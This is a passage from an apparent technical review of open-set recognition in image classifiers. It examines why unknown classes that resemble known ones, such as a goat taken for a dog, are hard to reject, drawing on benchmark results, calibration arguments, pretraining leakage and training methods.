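With 1,000 known classes, the effect is stronger. If an unknown class is 14 links from all of them, moving it to 2 links from one reduces its total distance from 14,000 to 13,988, or by less than 0.1%. The total falls substantially only when the unknown class is close to many known classes. ImageNet's known classes include 116 kinds of dog, so the total for an unknown mammal includes 116 fairly short distances. An unknown kind of teapot is close to only one known teapot class, which barely lowers its total.

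Some classes in the Easy group may therefore closely resemble a known class. Vaze and colleagues show sample images in which the Hard classes look much more like their closest known class than the Easy ones do, so the rule must have worked at least partly. But any misplaced classes would make the Easy group harder than it should be, so the 5.9-point loss on ImageNet is probably smaller than it would be if classes were split by their similarity to the closest known class.

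The number of unknown classes mattered much less than their similarity to the known ones. On ImageNet, using ten times as many randomly chosen unknown classes lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The small drop makes sense because AUROC is an average over pairs of images. If 1,000 classes are a random sample of the available ones, 10,000 random classes should give the same average, apart from chance. Adding more kinds of unknown object doesn't make a system worse at rejecting the typical one, though more of them will probably be exceptional ones that look just like a known class.

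### Dogs against other four-legged animals

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2023) is the closest large test of the goat error. It uses the WordNet tree to divide ImageNet's 1,000 classes into known, "negative" and unknown classes in three different ways, called protocols. Negative classes are extra classes whose images a training method may use as examples of what to reject.

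| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
| P2 | 30 kinds of hunting dog | 31 other kinds of hunting dog | 55 other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed animals, plants and objects | 97 from the same mix | 164 from the same mix |

Palechor and colleagues expected unknown images to be easy to reject in P1, harder in P2 and hardest in P3. They describe the unknown animals in P2 as fairly distant from dogs in meaning but similar in visible features such as fur. They caution that classes close together in WordNet do not necessarily look alike. They report their results as curves for three training methods. In P2 and P3, a classifier trained in the ordinary way gave many unknown images a very high probability of belonging to a known class.

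Bisgin and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 with more scores and published AUROCs. Their ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, was trained with the usual loss on the known classes alone. The negative classes are therefore also unknown to it, so each protocol provides two tests of the same network, one with the negative classes and one with the unknown classes. The table uses MLS. Its last column gives the share of known images that the classifier accepts and labels correctly when the threshold lets through 1% of the unknown images.

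| Known classes | Classes to reject | AUROC | Correct at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Not animals | 96.9 | 50.3 |
| Dogs | Other four-legged animals | 86.0 | 21.9 |
| Hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals | 85.2 | 28.0 |
| Hunting dogs | Other hunting dogs | 73.2 | 10.9 |
| Mixed | Mixed, the unknown classes | 83.6 | 21.1 |
| Mixed | Mixed, the negative classes | 72.0 | 12.3 |

When the known classes are dogs, changing the unknown classes from non-animal objects to other four-legged animals lowers AUROC by 11 points, but the practical loss is larger. Without any rejection, the network labels 67.8% of the dog images correctly. This falls to 50.3% if the network may accept only 1% of the objects, and to 21.9% if it may accept only 1% of the four-legged animals. These results support Bisgin and colleagues, who strongly discourage using AUROC in open-set work because it ignores whether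 accepted images get the right label.

The two tests of dogs against other four-legged animals gave similar results, 86.0% and 85.2%, although one network had 116 known dog classes and the other only 30. Performance is 12 points lower when the unknown classes are hunting dogs. Among dogs and their relatives, performance therefore falls in the order the tree predicts.

Visual features probably explain that order. A feature that all dogs share, such as a muzzle, doesn't help a network trained only on dogs to tell them apart, so the network learns coat patterns, ear shapes and proportions. A teapot has few of these features, a fox or a wolf has many, and another hunting dog may have nearly all of them. The 86.0% figure is an average over four-legged animals ranging from wolves and foxes to bears and hoofed animals, so the figure for goats alone could be well above it.

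P3 fits this pattern less well. Palechor and colleagues drew its negative and unknown classes from the same broad categories and meant both to be similar to the known ones. Yet the AUROCs for the two groups differ by 11.6 points, about as much as the gap between objects and animals in P1. Some broad categories may have supplied more classes to one group than to the other, or the negative classes may look more like the known ones. Since a gap this large can arise between groups meant to be equally close to the known classes, distance in the tree may not explain the whole gap in P1.

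Similarity also reduced the advantage of MLS over the maximum softmax probability (MSP). MLS was 8.8 points better than MSP for dogs against objects, but 1.6 points worse for the negative classes in P3.

### Near and far sets in OpenOOD

OpenOOD is a shared software library and set of benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection. It treats all the classes in one dataset as known and takes unknown images from other datasets, which it groups into near and far. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran 35 methods in the first version, *OpenOOD*. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, and each comes from a single run. The table gives AUROC in percent.

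| Known classes | MSP, near | MSP, far | MLS, near | MLS, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 69.3 | 86.2 | 73.6 | 92.3 |

On ImageNet, MLS scored 18.7 points lower on the near sets than on the far sets, three times the drop from the Easy to the Hard group in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks may come from image style. Yang, Wang and colleagues define near sets as differing from the known images only in class, and far sets as also differing obviously in domain. Their far sets for ImageNet were handwritten digits, house numbers and close-ups of textures. A network can reject a handwritten digit without having learned any of the features that distinguish a goat from a dog. In the Semantic Shift Benchmark, both the Easy and the Hard images come from the larger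 ImageNet database, so style can explain much less of the gap there.

When the known classes came from CIFAR-100, the expected order reversed. With both scores, the network rejected the near sets (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet) slightly better than digits, clothing, textures and scenes. This happened with 8 of the 13 scores that needed no special training. Vaze and colleagues found something similar on a CIFAR-100 network, where MLS had an AUROC of 77.7% against CIFAR-10 images but only 73.5% against random noise. This is consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, because an image can activate the features of a known class without looking like that class to a person, and with 100 classes there are many features to activate.

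Not every score shows the reversal. One based on the distance to the nearest training images reached 79.9% on the near sets and 82.2% on the far ones. So whether images that look "far" to a human observer, which is what the term means in these benchmarks, are easy to reject depends on the network and the score.

### Groups defined by their difficulty

The next version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), changed the ImageNet groups. The near group now consists of SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 classes, taken from the Hard group of the Semantic Shift Benchmark) and NINCO, a smaller hand-checked collection. The far group has textures, the nature photographs of iNaturalist, and OpenImage-O, a set of varied photographs. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O were in the near group in 2022, so a "near" score from 2022 isn't comparable with one from 2023 or later.

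For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by content, calling photographs of objects near and digits, textures and scenes far. They found this impractical for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost anything is close to one of them. Instead, they grouped sets by how well existing detectors did on them and called the difficult ones near. They then observed that near sets have much lower AUROCs and took this as confirmation that the groups differ in difficulty.

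Grouping test sets as near or far by how well detectors perform on them makes the comparison circular as evidence about similarity. If a set is called near because detectors fail on it, the failures can't show that nearness causes them. The set could be difficult because its images are blurred, badly labelled or unusually small. SSB-hard is partly exempt, since Vaze and colleagues chose its classes by path distance before anyone measured their difficulty in OpenOOD. But the comparison with the far group is still between sets sorted by outcome.

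The criterion for calling a set near has since become rather loose. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still tests on SSB-hard and NINCO, and it calls SSB-hard near because its classes are outside the usual 1,000 but inside the larger ImageNet database. This is a weaker condition than a short path distance, since thousands of classes meet it, including all of those in Vaze and colleagues' Easy group.

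Recent papers also often merge the near and far groups. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) keeps the groups of OpenOOD v1.5 but reports one average over all the unknown sets. On ImageNet the average AUROC was 81.6% for MSP and 84.3% for MLS, both copied from the 2023 benchmark, and 88.3% for the best version of the paper's own method. These averages don't show how well a method detects unknown classes that resemble known ones. Two of the five sets are near and three are far, so an average of 88.3% could come from 80% on the near sets and about 94% on the far ones, or from 72% and 99%.

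The most recent results reported separately for a near set are the 2025 NINCO figures above, from Müller and Hein and from Rabinowitz and colleagues. The differences between networks are larger than the gains many papers claim for one method over another, and none of the results is good enough to call the problem of near unknowns solved.

Park and colleagues measure nearness without using detection accuracy, by computing the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss changes when the network's weights change slightly. On ImageNet, the trace, a summary of the overall curvature, was 1.7 times as high for the near sets as for known images, and 2.3 times as high for the far sets. On CIFAR-100, where content defines the groups, the ratios were 2.4 and 2.5, so the trace barely distinguished near from far. Curvature in the single steepest direction did distinguish them, at 2.2 times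 the value for known images in the near sets and 7.4 times in the far sets. Curvature has the same weakness as feature distance, because it comes from the trained network and so describes how unfamiliar images are to that particular network.

### Known objects in the unknown set

A test can also make near classes look harder than they are because some of the "unknown" images show known objects. Suppose a share c of the unknown images is mislabelled in this way and gets the same scores as ordinary known images. A random known image beats such an image half the time, so a detector with a true AUROC of A appears to have

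A_measured = (1 − c) × A + c × 50%

Even a perfect detector can't get above 95% if c is 10%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues found that 2,502 of TinyImageNet's 10,000 test images, a quarter of the set, showed CIFAR-100 classes, and removed them before using the rest as unknowns for CIFAR-100. If they had left those images in, a true AUROC of 80% would have appeared as about 72.5%. That loss is as large as many of the gaps between easy and hard classes. They also removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images for CIFAR-10, and 1,305 images from the scene collection Places365.

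This problem should affect near classes more. A photograph of a goat on a farm may well have a dog in the background, but few photographs of handwritten digits do. Some near classes also overlap in meaning with known ones. If "puppy" were an unknown class and dog breeds were known, the path distance would be short and nearly every image would show a known breed. The benchmark would then count correct acceptances as errors.

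NINCO is an attempt to remove this confound. According to *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), people checked all 5,879 images in NINCO's 64 classes to make sure that none contains an object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Detectors still did poorly enough on NINCO for Zhang and colleagues to put it in the near group, so mislabelled images can't fully explain poor results on near sets. But NINCO and SSB-hard also differ in their classes and photographs, so we can't compare results on the two to work out how many points detectors lose to the errors in SSB-hard.

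Pretraining can cause the opposite error, in which the network has already been trained on a supposedly "unknown" class. Researchers usually start bird, car and aircraft classifiers from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes. Vaze and colleagues started theirs from a network trained without labels on photographs of places. If they had used an ImageNet network, all but the last layer would already have been trained on some of the unknown species, and the AUROCs would have been harder to interpret.

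### Too few known classes to define a class

Vaze and colleagues have a more basic objection to the older, small benchmarks. A classifier can't recognise a new class unless it is clear what counts as one class. They imagine a classifier trained on images of a Labrador and a British Shorthair cat, then shown a poodle and a Sphynx cat. Both new animals are unknown if the classes are breeds, but known if the classes are dogs and cats. The training images fit either definition, so no method could reliably give the right answer.

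A common benchmark trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and takes the unknown images from CIFAR-100 classes such as bicycle, bee, porcupine and baby. The four known classes differ in many ways, some of which have nothing to do with what the objects are. Vaze and colleagues' MLS classifier reached 97.9% AUROC on the version with ten unknown classes. They argue that a score like this can't show whether the network recognised new kinds of object or only a change in low-level image statistics. When the known classes are 100 bird species, it is much clearer that a class means a species.

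The objection is reasonable for the poodle but weaker for the goat, because no sensible way of grouping animals would put a goat with the Labradors and leave out a cat. As in the earlier sections, an error like that suggests a problem with the features more than an unclear question.

Adding known classes doesn't easily test the objection either. With more classes, the network learns more about what kind of difference separates one class from another, but it also has to learn finer features. In Dietterich and Guyer's CIFAR-100 experiment, 80 extra training classes raised AUROC by almost 13 points, and either effect could explain the gain. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the number of known classes fixed and changing only how they are related. One network could train on 20 dog breeds and another on 20 unrelated animals, and both could be tested on the same unknown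 breeds and animals.

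## Whether stronger classifiers and larger pretraining close the gap

Vaze and colleagues asked in the title of their paper whether a good closed-set classifier is all that open-set recognition needs. They found that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes also tend to separate known from unknown images better, and concluded that they had too little evidence to answer "no". If they are right, ordinary progress in image classification should make errors like the goat labelled "dog" less common. But even if a network gets better at rejecting both goats and teapots, goats can remain harder to reject.

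### How closely AUROC follows accuracy

The table gives Pearson correlations between closed-set accuracy and AUROC. A correlation of 1 means the results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Easy and Hard are the ImageNet groups of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

| Networks compared | Unknown classes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A small network trained with three methods | Standard small benchmarks | 0.95 |
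| Several architectures trained on ImageNet | Hard | 0.88 |
| Several architectures trained on ImageNet | Easy | 0.63 |
| ResNets trained on ImageNet | Hard | 0.99 |
| ResNets trained on ImageNet | Easy | 1.00 |

Part of the 0.95 correlation between accuracy and AUROC reflects differences in difficulty among the datasets it combines. Almost any method achieves high accuracy and AUROC on handwritten digits, while both are lower on TinyImageNet. The ResNet figures avoid this problem because those networks all use the same known and unknown classes.

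Vaze and colleagues also changed the training of one small network on TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Earlier papers reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP), not far above chance. With better training and the maximum logit score (MLS), the same kind of network reached 83.0% without training on any examples of unknown objects. The table shows the main steps, all with MLS.

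| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the training data | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes, smoother schedule for the learning rate | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random changes to the training images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 passes | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks averaged | 85.3 | 84.0 |

Nearly half of the AUROC gain from 57.7% to 83.0% came from longer training. The earlier researchers had trained their network for only 30 passes, and training for 100 passes raised the AUROC to 68.9% with MSP. The choice of score mattered much less, since the final single network reached 82.7% with MSP.

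Better training also removed most of the advantage of purpose-built methods. ARPL+CS, one of the best at the time, rose from a published AUROC of 78.2% on TinyImageNet to 82.5% when Vaze and colleagues improved its training in a similar way. Its average AUROC over six small benchmarks differed from that of the plain classifier with MLS by only 0.03 points.

But accuracy and AUROC did not rise in proportion. Moving from the first row to the second added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC. Warm-up and label smoothing together added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.8 of AUROC. Label smoothing trains the network to give the right class a probability somewhat below 100%, so it changes the scores directly as well as the accuracy.

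### The effect of mislabelled known images

Some of the correlation needs no improvement in how a network treats unknown objects. A classifier tends to give low scores to the known images that it labels wrongly, and unknown images can easily outscore those. A more accurate classifier has fewer of them. If a is closed-set accuracy, then

AUROC = a × AUROC_right + (1 − a) × AUROC_wrong

where the two AUROCs on the right compare unknown images with correctly labelled and wrongly labelled known images.

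Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 56 ImageNet classifiers on separating known images from unknown ones. With MSP, the average AUROC was 90.7% for known images that the classifier labelled correctly and 67.7% for those it labelled wrongly. If those two values stay fixed and accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the overall AUROC rises from 81.5% to 86.1%, even though the scores of unknown images such as the goat haven't changed.

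At the same rate, the 19.9-point rise in accuracy between the first and fifth rows of the TinyImageNet table would account for about 4.6 points of the 13.4-point gain in AUROC. The estimate is rough because the two values come from ImageNet networks and from MSP.

Other scores depend less on whether the label is right. GRAM, which compares feature statistics from many layers of the network with those of the training images, had an AUROC of 89.7% for both correctly and wrongly labelled images. Krumpl and colleagues found that the AUROCs for these two groups rose and fell together across the networks, so mislabelled images can't explain the whole relation between accuracy and detection.

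### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect better classifiers to be better at rejection. It uses calibration, the match between a classifier's stated probabilities and how often it is right. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(predicted class is correct | stated probability = p) = p

for every p. Of the images that it labels with 80% probability, it must label 80% correctly.

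Their argument starts from the training loss. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between some blurred photographs, of which 70% show dogs and 30% show frogs. The average cross-entropy loss on these photographs is 0.61 if the network gives "dog" a probability of 70%, and 0.76 if it gives 90%. The true proportion always gives the lowest loss, which makes cross-entropy a "proper scoring rule". With unlimited training data, a network that minimises such a loss is perfectly calibrated.

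Real networks are trained on limited data, so Vaze and colleagues assume that a network with lower test error is closer to this ideal and therefore better calibrated. Low confidence from such a network should be a more reliable sign that its label is wrong. Any known label is wrong for an unknown object, so they expect a stronger classifier to detect unknown objects better when low-confidence inputs are rejected.

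Good calibration on the known classes doesn't imply low confidence on unknown ones. Calibration describes only images from the known classes, and the training loss includes no images from an unknown class such as goats. A classifier could give every known image a top probability of 90%, label 90% of them correctly, and give every goat a 95% probability of being a dog. It would be perfectly calibrated on the known classes, but its AUROC for separating them from goats would be zero.

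Higher accuracy doesn't remove the problem. A perfectly calibrated classifier that labels every known image correctly must give each one a probability of 100%. If it also gives 100% to every image of a goat, an unknown class, its AUROC for separating known from unknown images is 50%. Higher accuracy is more likely to help if the network responds to unknown images as it does to difficult known ones. It may do so for a blurred or unusual animal, but might not for a clear photograph of a goat with strong dog features.

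A small test also suggests that improving calibration on the known classes does little to improve detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then applied temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant to make the probabilities more accurate. The average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy fell from 2.2% to 1.5%, but average AUROC rose only from 86.7% to 86.8%. The network was already fairly well calibrated, so there was little room for a larger change.

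### Where the correlation weakens

The networks in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison differed in architecture or, within the ResNet family, probably mainly in size. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and training set (ImageNet) fixed and varied only the training method. They tested 21 familiarity scores on eight sets of unknown images. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree rather than how closely the data fit a straight line.

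AUROC rose with accuracy up to the standard ResNet-50's 76.2%, with a correlation of 0.38. At and above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Over the whole range it was 0.04, so accuracy barely predicted detection performance. AUROC showed the same rise and slight fall for both near and far unknowns.

The −0.08 is too close to zero to show that accuracy itself does harm. The rise is also hard to interpret, because most of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately altered images and changes its logits as well as its accuracy. The better-supported finding is that further gains in accuracy don't reliably improve rejection.

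MSP improved steeply as accuracy rose to the level of the standard network, while scores based on distances between feature vectors improved more modestly. At higher accuracies, SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the network's activations before scoring, became clearly worse. Krumpl and colleagues attribute such losses to training techniques like MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. These techniques can raise accuracy, but they also narrow the range of maximum logits across images, so known and unknown images overlap more.

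These results are compatible with those of Vaze and colleagues. A larger network may learn better features for both tasks, and a badly trained network may improve on both with proper training. But a technique that adds the last few points of accuracy to an already good network can change the scores in an unhelpful way.

A broader survey, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), found a similar weakening across 525 published classifiers tested with MSP. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65, but among the most accurate fifth of the networks it was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the difficulty of the unknown classes. Some weakening is normal when the networks differ less in accuracy, but accuracy is still a poor guide for choosing among the most accurate ones.

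*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) measured how consistently networks give their correct labels on known images higher confidence than their wrong ones. This was a better predictor than accuracy of how well they detected the most difficult unknown classes. An accurate network can still do this badly, for example by being as confident in its few mistakes as in its correct labels.

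### Tighter clusters can hurt

Accuracy and rejection can move in opposite directions, as they do with CenterLoss. This extra training penalty on the distance between each image's feature vector and the centre of its class pulls the vectors for dogs closer together, and likewise those for frogs. That seems helpful for rejection, because compact classes appear to leave more empty space for unknown objects.

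Ray compared two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with this penalty and one without. The penalty raised closed-set accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that the penalty narrows the region between the classes, where unknown images might otherwise stand out. It may also make the features vary in too few directions for the Mahalanobis distance to work well.

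Another possible reason is that, to group all dogs together, the network has to ignore ways in which dogs differ from one another, such as ear shape or muzzle length. A goat may differ from a typical dog in the same ways, so ignoring them also moves the goat towards the centre of the dog cluster.

The evidence is limited because each side of the comparison is a single training run. Five runs with the penalty had average AUROCs between 92.1% and 94.5%, and the network without it scored only slightly above the best of them. The unknown images were house numbers, random noise and 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and Ray had left out CIFAR-100 classes that closely resembled the known ones. The result gives reason to doubt that tighter clusters always help, but it doesn't measure their effect on unknown classes that resemble known ones.

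### Similar classes remain harder

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC across networks doesn't show whether the gap between Easy and Hard unknown classes shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose three networks, from least to most accurate, have AUROCs of 76%, 81% and 86% on the Easy classes and 70%, 75% and 80% on the Hard ones. AUROC rises with accuracy on both groups, but the gap stays at 6 points.

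Vaze and colleagues found that stronger classifiers improve open-set recognition but don't close the gap between Easy and Hard unknown classes. Their car classifier labelled 97.1% of known cars correctly, but its open-set classification rate (OSCR) was still 11 points lower on Hard classes than on Easy ones. Their bird classifier was less accurate, at 86.2%, and its OSCR fell by about 7 points. The two datasets define Easy and Hard differently, so these drops aren't directly comparable, but high accuracy on known cars did not make similar unknown cars easy to reject.

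Galil and colleagues tested the gap on many more networks by building a separate scale of difficulty for each one. They took unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection, and removed those that contained, belonged to or were parts of a known class. The procedure then had three steps:

- average the network's MSP over 150 images of each unknown class
- sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000
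- pick eleven groups at equal steps from easiest to hardest, and test the network on 50 other images per class

AUROC fell as difficulty increased for all 525 networks, including the most accurate, and was close to chance at the hardest level. But the method makes some of this decline inevitable, because a class enters a network's hardest group only if that network has already given the class's images high scores.

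Most unknown classes were easy for some networks and hard for others, but a few were in the hardest group for most or all of them. One was the viceroy, a butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, a known class. A viceroy has a black line across its hindwing that a monarch lacks. Each of the 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroys "monarch".

The networks' error was being confident enough to accept the images as known. The label itself is expected, since a network that must choose a known class has no better option. The black line is visible in a clear photograph, but the networks had little need for it to tell the known classes apart.

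In newer tests by Krumpl and colleagues, near unknowns were again the hardest of four categories. The category of unknown image accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than the training method, the score or any combination of the two. The near and far groups for ImageNet partly reflect earlier detection results, so these tests are stronger evidence that the difference in difficulty persists than that similarity causes it.

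### Pretraining and the human comparison

The gap must shrink if AUROC approaches 100% for both groups, and large pretrained networks once seemed close to achieving this. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k to classify the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The unknown images came from CIFAR-10, whose automobiles and trucks, for example, resemble the buses and pickup trucks of CIFAR-100.

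Fort and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to raise the best AUROC on this test from about 85% to 96%. Under the normal model of scores used earlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images would accept about 57% of unknown images at the old AUROC and 20% at the new one. The same approach reached an AUROC of about 98% or more on far unknowns such as house numbers, so only a small gap remained between near and far unknowns.

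Fort and colleagues also took the test themselves. They looked at random images from both collections and tried to pick out those from CIFAR-10, reaching an estimated AUROC of 96%. They had to remember only the 10 CIFAR-10 classes, which is easier than learning all 100 known classes. They did not claim that 96% was the best a person could do. Some errors may reflect missing detail, since the images are only 32 pixels wide.

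The 2021 results already showed that accuracy was not the whole explanation. For all the networks below, the known classes were those in CIFAR-100, and the figures are percentages. BiT is a large convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | yes | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 |
| ViT | yes | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 |
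| ViT, stopped early | yes | 88.7 | 93.1 | 88.8 |
| ViT pretrained with DINO | no | 89.0 | 88.8 | 81.3 |

BiT was slightly more accurate than the first ViT, but its AUROC was 5 to 8 points lower. The last two rows compare pretraining with and without labels. DINO learns from images alone, by matching different views of the same picture. Fort and colleagues stopped training the labelled network early so that its accuracy was about the same as DINO's. Its AUROC was still higher than DINO's, by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis distance and 7.6 points with MSP.

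### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

Labels may help because they produce better features in general, and also because they include the "unknown" classes. ImageNet-21k contains labelled photographs of dogs, frogs, trucks and thousands of other things, so the transformer had probably learned to distinguish an automobile from a bus before Fort and colleagues treated automobiles as an unknown class.

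Vaze and colleagues avoided ImageNet networks in their bird, car and aircraft tests to prevent such leakage of unknown classes into pretraining. In one of their ImageNet results, a vision transformer did better on the unknown classes than its accuracy predicted, for both the Easy and the Hard group, but they point out that its pretraining had included categories from both groups. The last stage of training used only the known classes, which removed the unknown labels from the output but not necessarily the features learned from those classes.

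Suppose a network learns a feature for horns while being pretrained to tell goats from dogs. A researcher then trains it to name only birds, dogs and frogs, and tests it with goats as an unknown class. The horn feature may survive this training and still separate goats from dogs in feature space. If the network rejects the goats, the test shows that it can reject an animal it once learned to recognise, but not how it would treat a horned animal that its pretraining never covered.

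Galil and colleagues' results have the same weakness. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved detection when they compared networks that differed only in whether they had been pretrained. But all their unknown images came from ImageNet-21k, so a pretrained network may have already learned from the test images. At the harder levels, pretraining still helped less than distillation, in which a network learns to copy another network's outputs.

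Despite leakage, a pretrained network is a sensible choice for an operator who expects ordinary animals and vehicles, because it has already learned about most of them. The AUROC becomes misleading when the operator expects something new, such as a species or machine part that was rare or missing in the pretraining data. Researchers could measure the effect of leakage by pretraining two networks on the same number of images, one with the unknown classes and their close relatives and one without them.

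### Vision-language models and current encoders

Leakage is even harder to rule out for vision-language models, which learn from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs and classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the known classes. Its best version outperformed 96% of the other networks in Galil and colleagues' survey at detecting unknown classes, without training on ImageNet's labels. It did well mainly at the easier levels, so a very large and varied training set did not remove the effect of difficulty.

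*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that more accurate vision-language classifiers were better at detecting unknown objects, but it found no clear relation between the two abilities in object detectors. The detector ViLD was the best at finding and naming known objects but the worst at flagging unknown ones.

In the same study, adding more and more class names to such a model worsened both its accuracy and its detection of unknown objects, because each extra name is another label that an image can match by mistake. The test was a smaller version of giving the model every noun in the dictionary so that no class would be unknown. Neither this study nor the survey by Galil and colleagues tested multimodal assistants, which can answer "none of these" in words.

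The problem seems to persist in more recent results with large encoders. The plankton classifier described at the start used DINOv2 and was very accurate on its known classes, but it was highly confident about many unknown images. In Müller and Hein's NINCO tests, the more accurate of two networks accepted nearly twice as many unknown images as the other.

Classes that look alike to people can be easy to separate. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), each known class is one cow, and the unknown classes are other cattle. Two encoders identified known cows from muzzle photographs with over 99% accuracy and separated them from unknown cattle with AUROCs of 99.2% and 99.6%. At a threshold that accepted 1% of the unknown images, the encoders accepted and correctly identified 96.4% and 98.1% of the known ones. The comparable figure for an ordinary ImageNet classifier was 10.9% when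 the known and unknown classes were all hunting dogs.

The cattle test used ideal thresholds that an operator could not set in advance, and all its photographs came from one dataset. The contrast still makes sense, because the ridges on a muzzle are individual, like a fingerprint. The details that separate two known cows therefore also separate a known cow from an unknown one. But horns separate a bighorn from a cat and a hog, not from an ox. A stronger classifier should help most when the kinds of differences it learns among the known classes also set the unknown classes apart.

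## Methods designed for unknown classes that resemble known ones

If training on the known classes doesn't lead a network to notice a goat's horns, the network has to learn about them some other way. Some researchers change the training loss, others add training images that stand in for goats, and others add the word "goat" to the labels that a test image can match.

### Training against coarse categories

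In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues call an unknown object a "familiarity trap" when a network confidently mistakes it for a similar known class. They studied these errors on iNat2021, which contains 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species, all from random weights, so no network could have seen the unknown species in pretraining.

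Each unknown species was graded by the number of steps up the tree of life to the smallest group that also contains a known species. That group is a genus at one step and a family at two, and the unknowns at seven steps are plants and fungi. This measure depends only on the closest known relative, unlike the one used for the ImageNet split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

Their method discourages features that a whole group of classes shares. Besides its usual output for species, the network gets an extra linear output for each coarser level, such as genus and family. If L₀ is the cross-entropy loss for species and L_t is the loss at coarser level t, the encoder minimises

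L = L₀ − λ Σ_t L_t

The coarse outputs learn to predict the genus and family, while the minus sign pushes the encoder towards features that make this difficult. Suppose genus is the only coarse level and λ is 0.25. For a photograph of a house sparrow, the network gives the right species a probability of 0.8 and the right genus 0.95. The loss is 0.22 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.21. If the encoder finds features that keep the species probability at 0.8 but lower the genus probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.22 − 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.05.

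In a classifier that knows many dog breeds and many bird species, this penalty would discourage the use of features such as fur and four legs, which all the dogs share. It would not help a classifier whose only classes are bird, dog and frog, because each group would have one member, and suppressing the features that identify the group would also suppress those that identify the class.

The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent for single networks using the maximum logit score (MLS). Each unknown species shares a genus with a known one. The middle row is for a variant with a plus sign in the loss, which encourages features that reveal the genus and family.

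| Training | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Insects, accuracy | Insects, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 67.4 | 68.0 | 82.9 | 75.3 |
| Coarse groups encouraged | 66.6 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| Coarse groups discouraged | 67.6 | 69.9 | 82.7 | 76.6 |

Discouraging the coarse groups raised AUROC for birds by 1.9 points without lowering accuracy. Under the normal model of scores used earlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known birds would still accept about 82% of the unknown ones, down from 84%.

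The middle row doesn't fit easily with the explanation behind the method, because encouraging the coarse groups also raised AUROC, by 1.3 points for both birds and insects. For insects, the two opposite penalties raised it equally. Lang and colleagues measured distances in feature space for the birds. As they expected, discouraging the groups pushed unknown species away from their closest known relatives, and encouraging the groups pulled them together. Since AUROC rose either way, the extra distance can't be the whole reason for the gain. Discouraging the groups did produce a larger area under the precision–recall curve than encouraging them, at 69.1% against 65.9% for birds and 75.9% against 74.9% for insects.

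The method consistently made networks worse at rejecting more distant unknowns. A bird classifier trained this way would be slightly better at rejecting an unknown gull and worse at rejecting a squirrel. With larger values of λ, networks got better at rejecting close relatives but less accurate on the known classes, until rejection got worse too. An operator who has no images of unknown classes can't find that turning point, so Lang and colleagues suggest a small value that doesn't reduce accuracy on the known classes. The method also needs a taxonomy, which many image collections lack.

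Finer labels improved the rejection of unknown classes without any penalty. Networks trained to classify birds by species were better at rejecting unknown birds from other genera, families and orders than networks trained to classify them only by those broader groups. This agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that extra training classes produce more specific features.

### The best score depends on similarity

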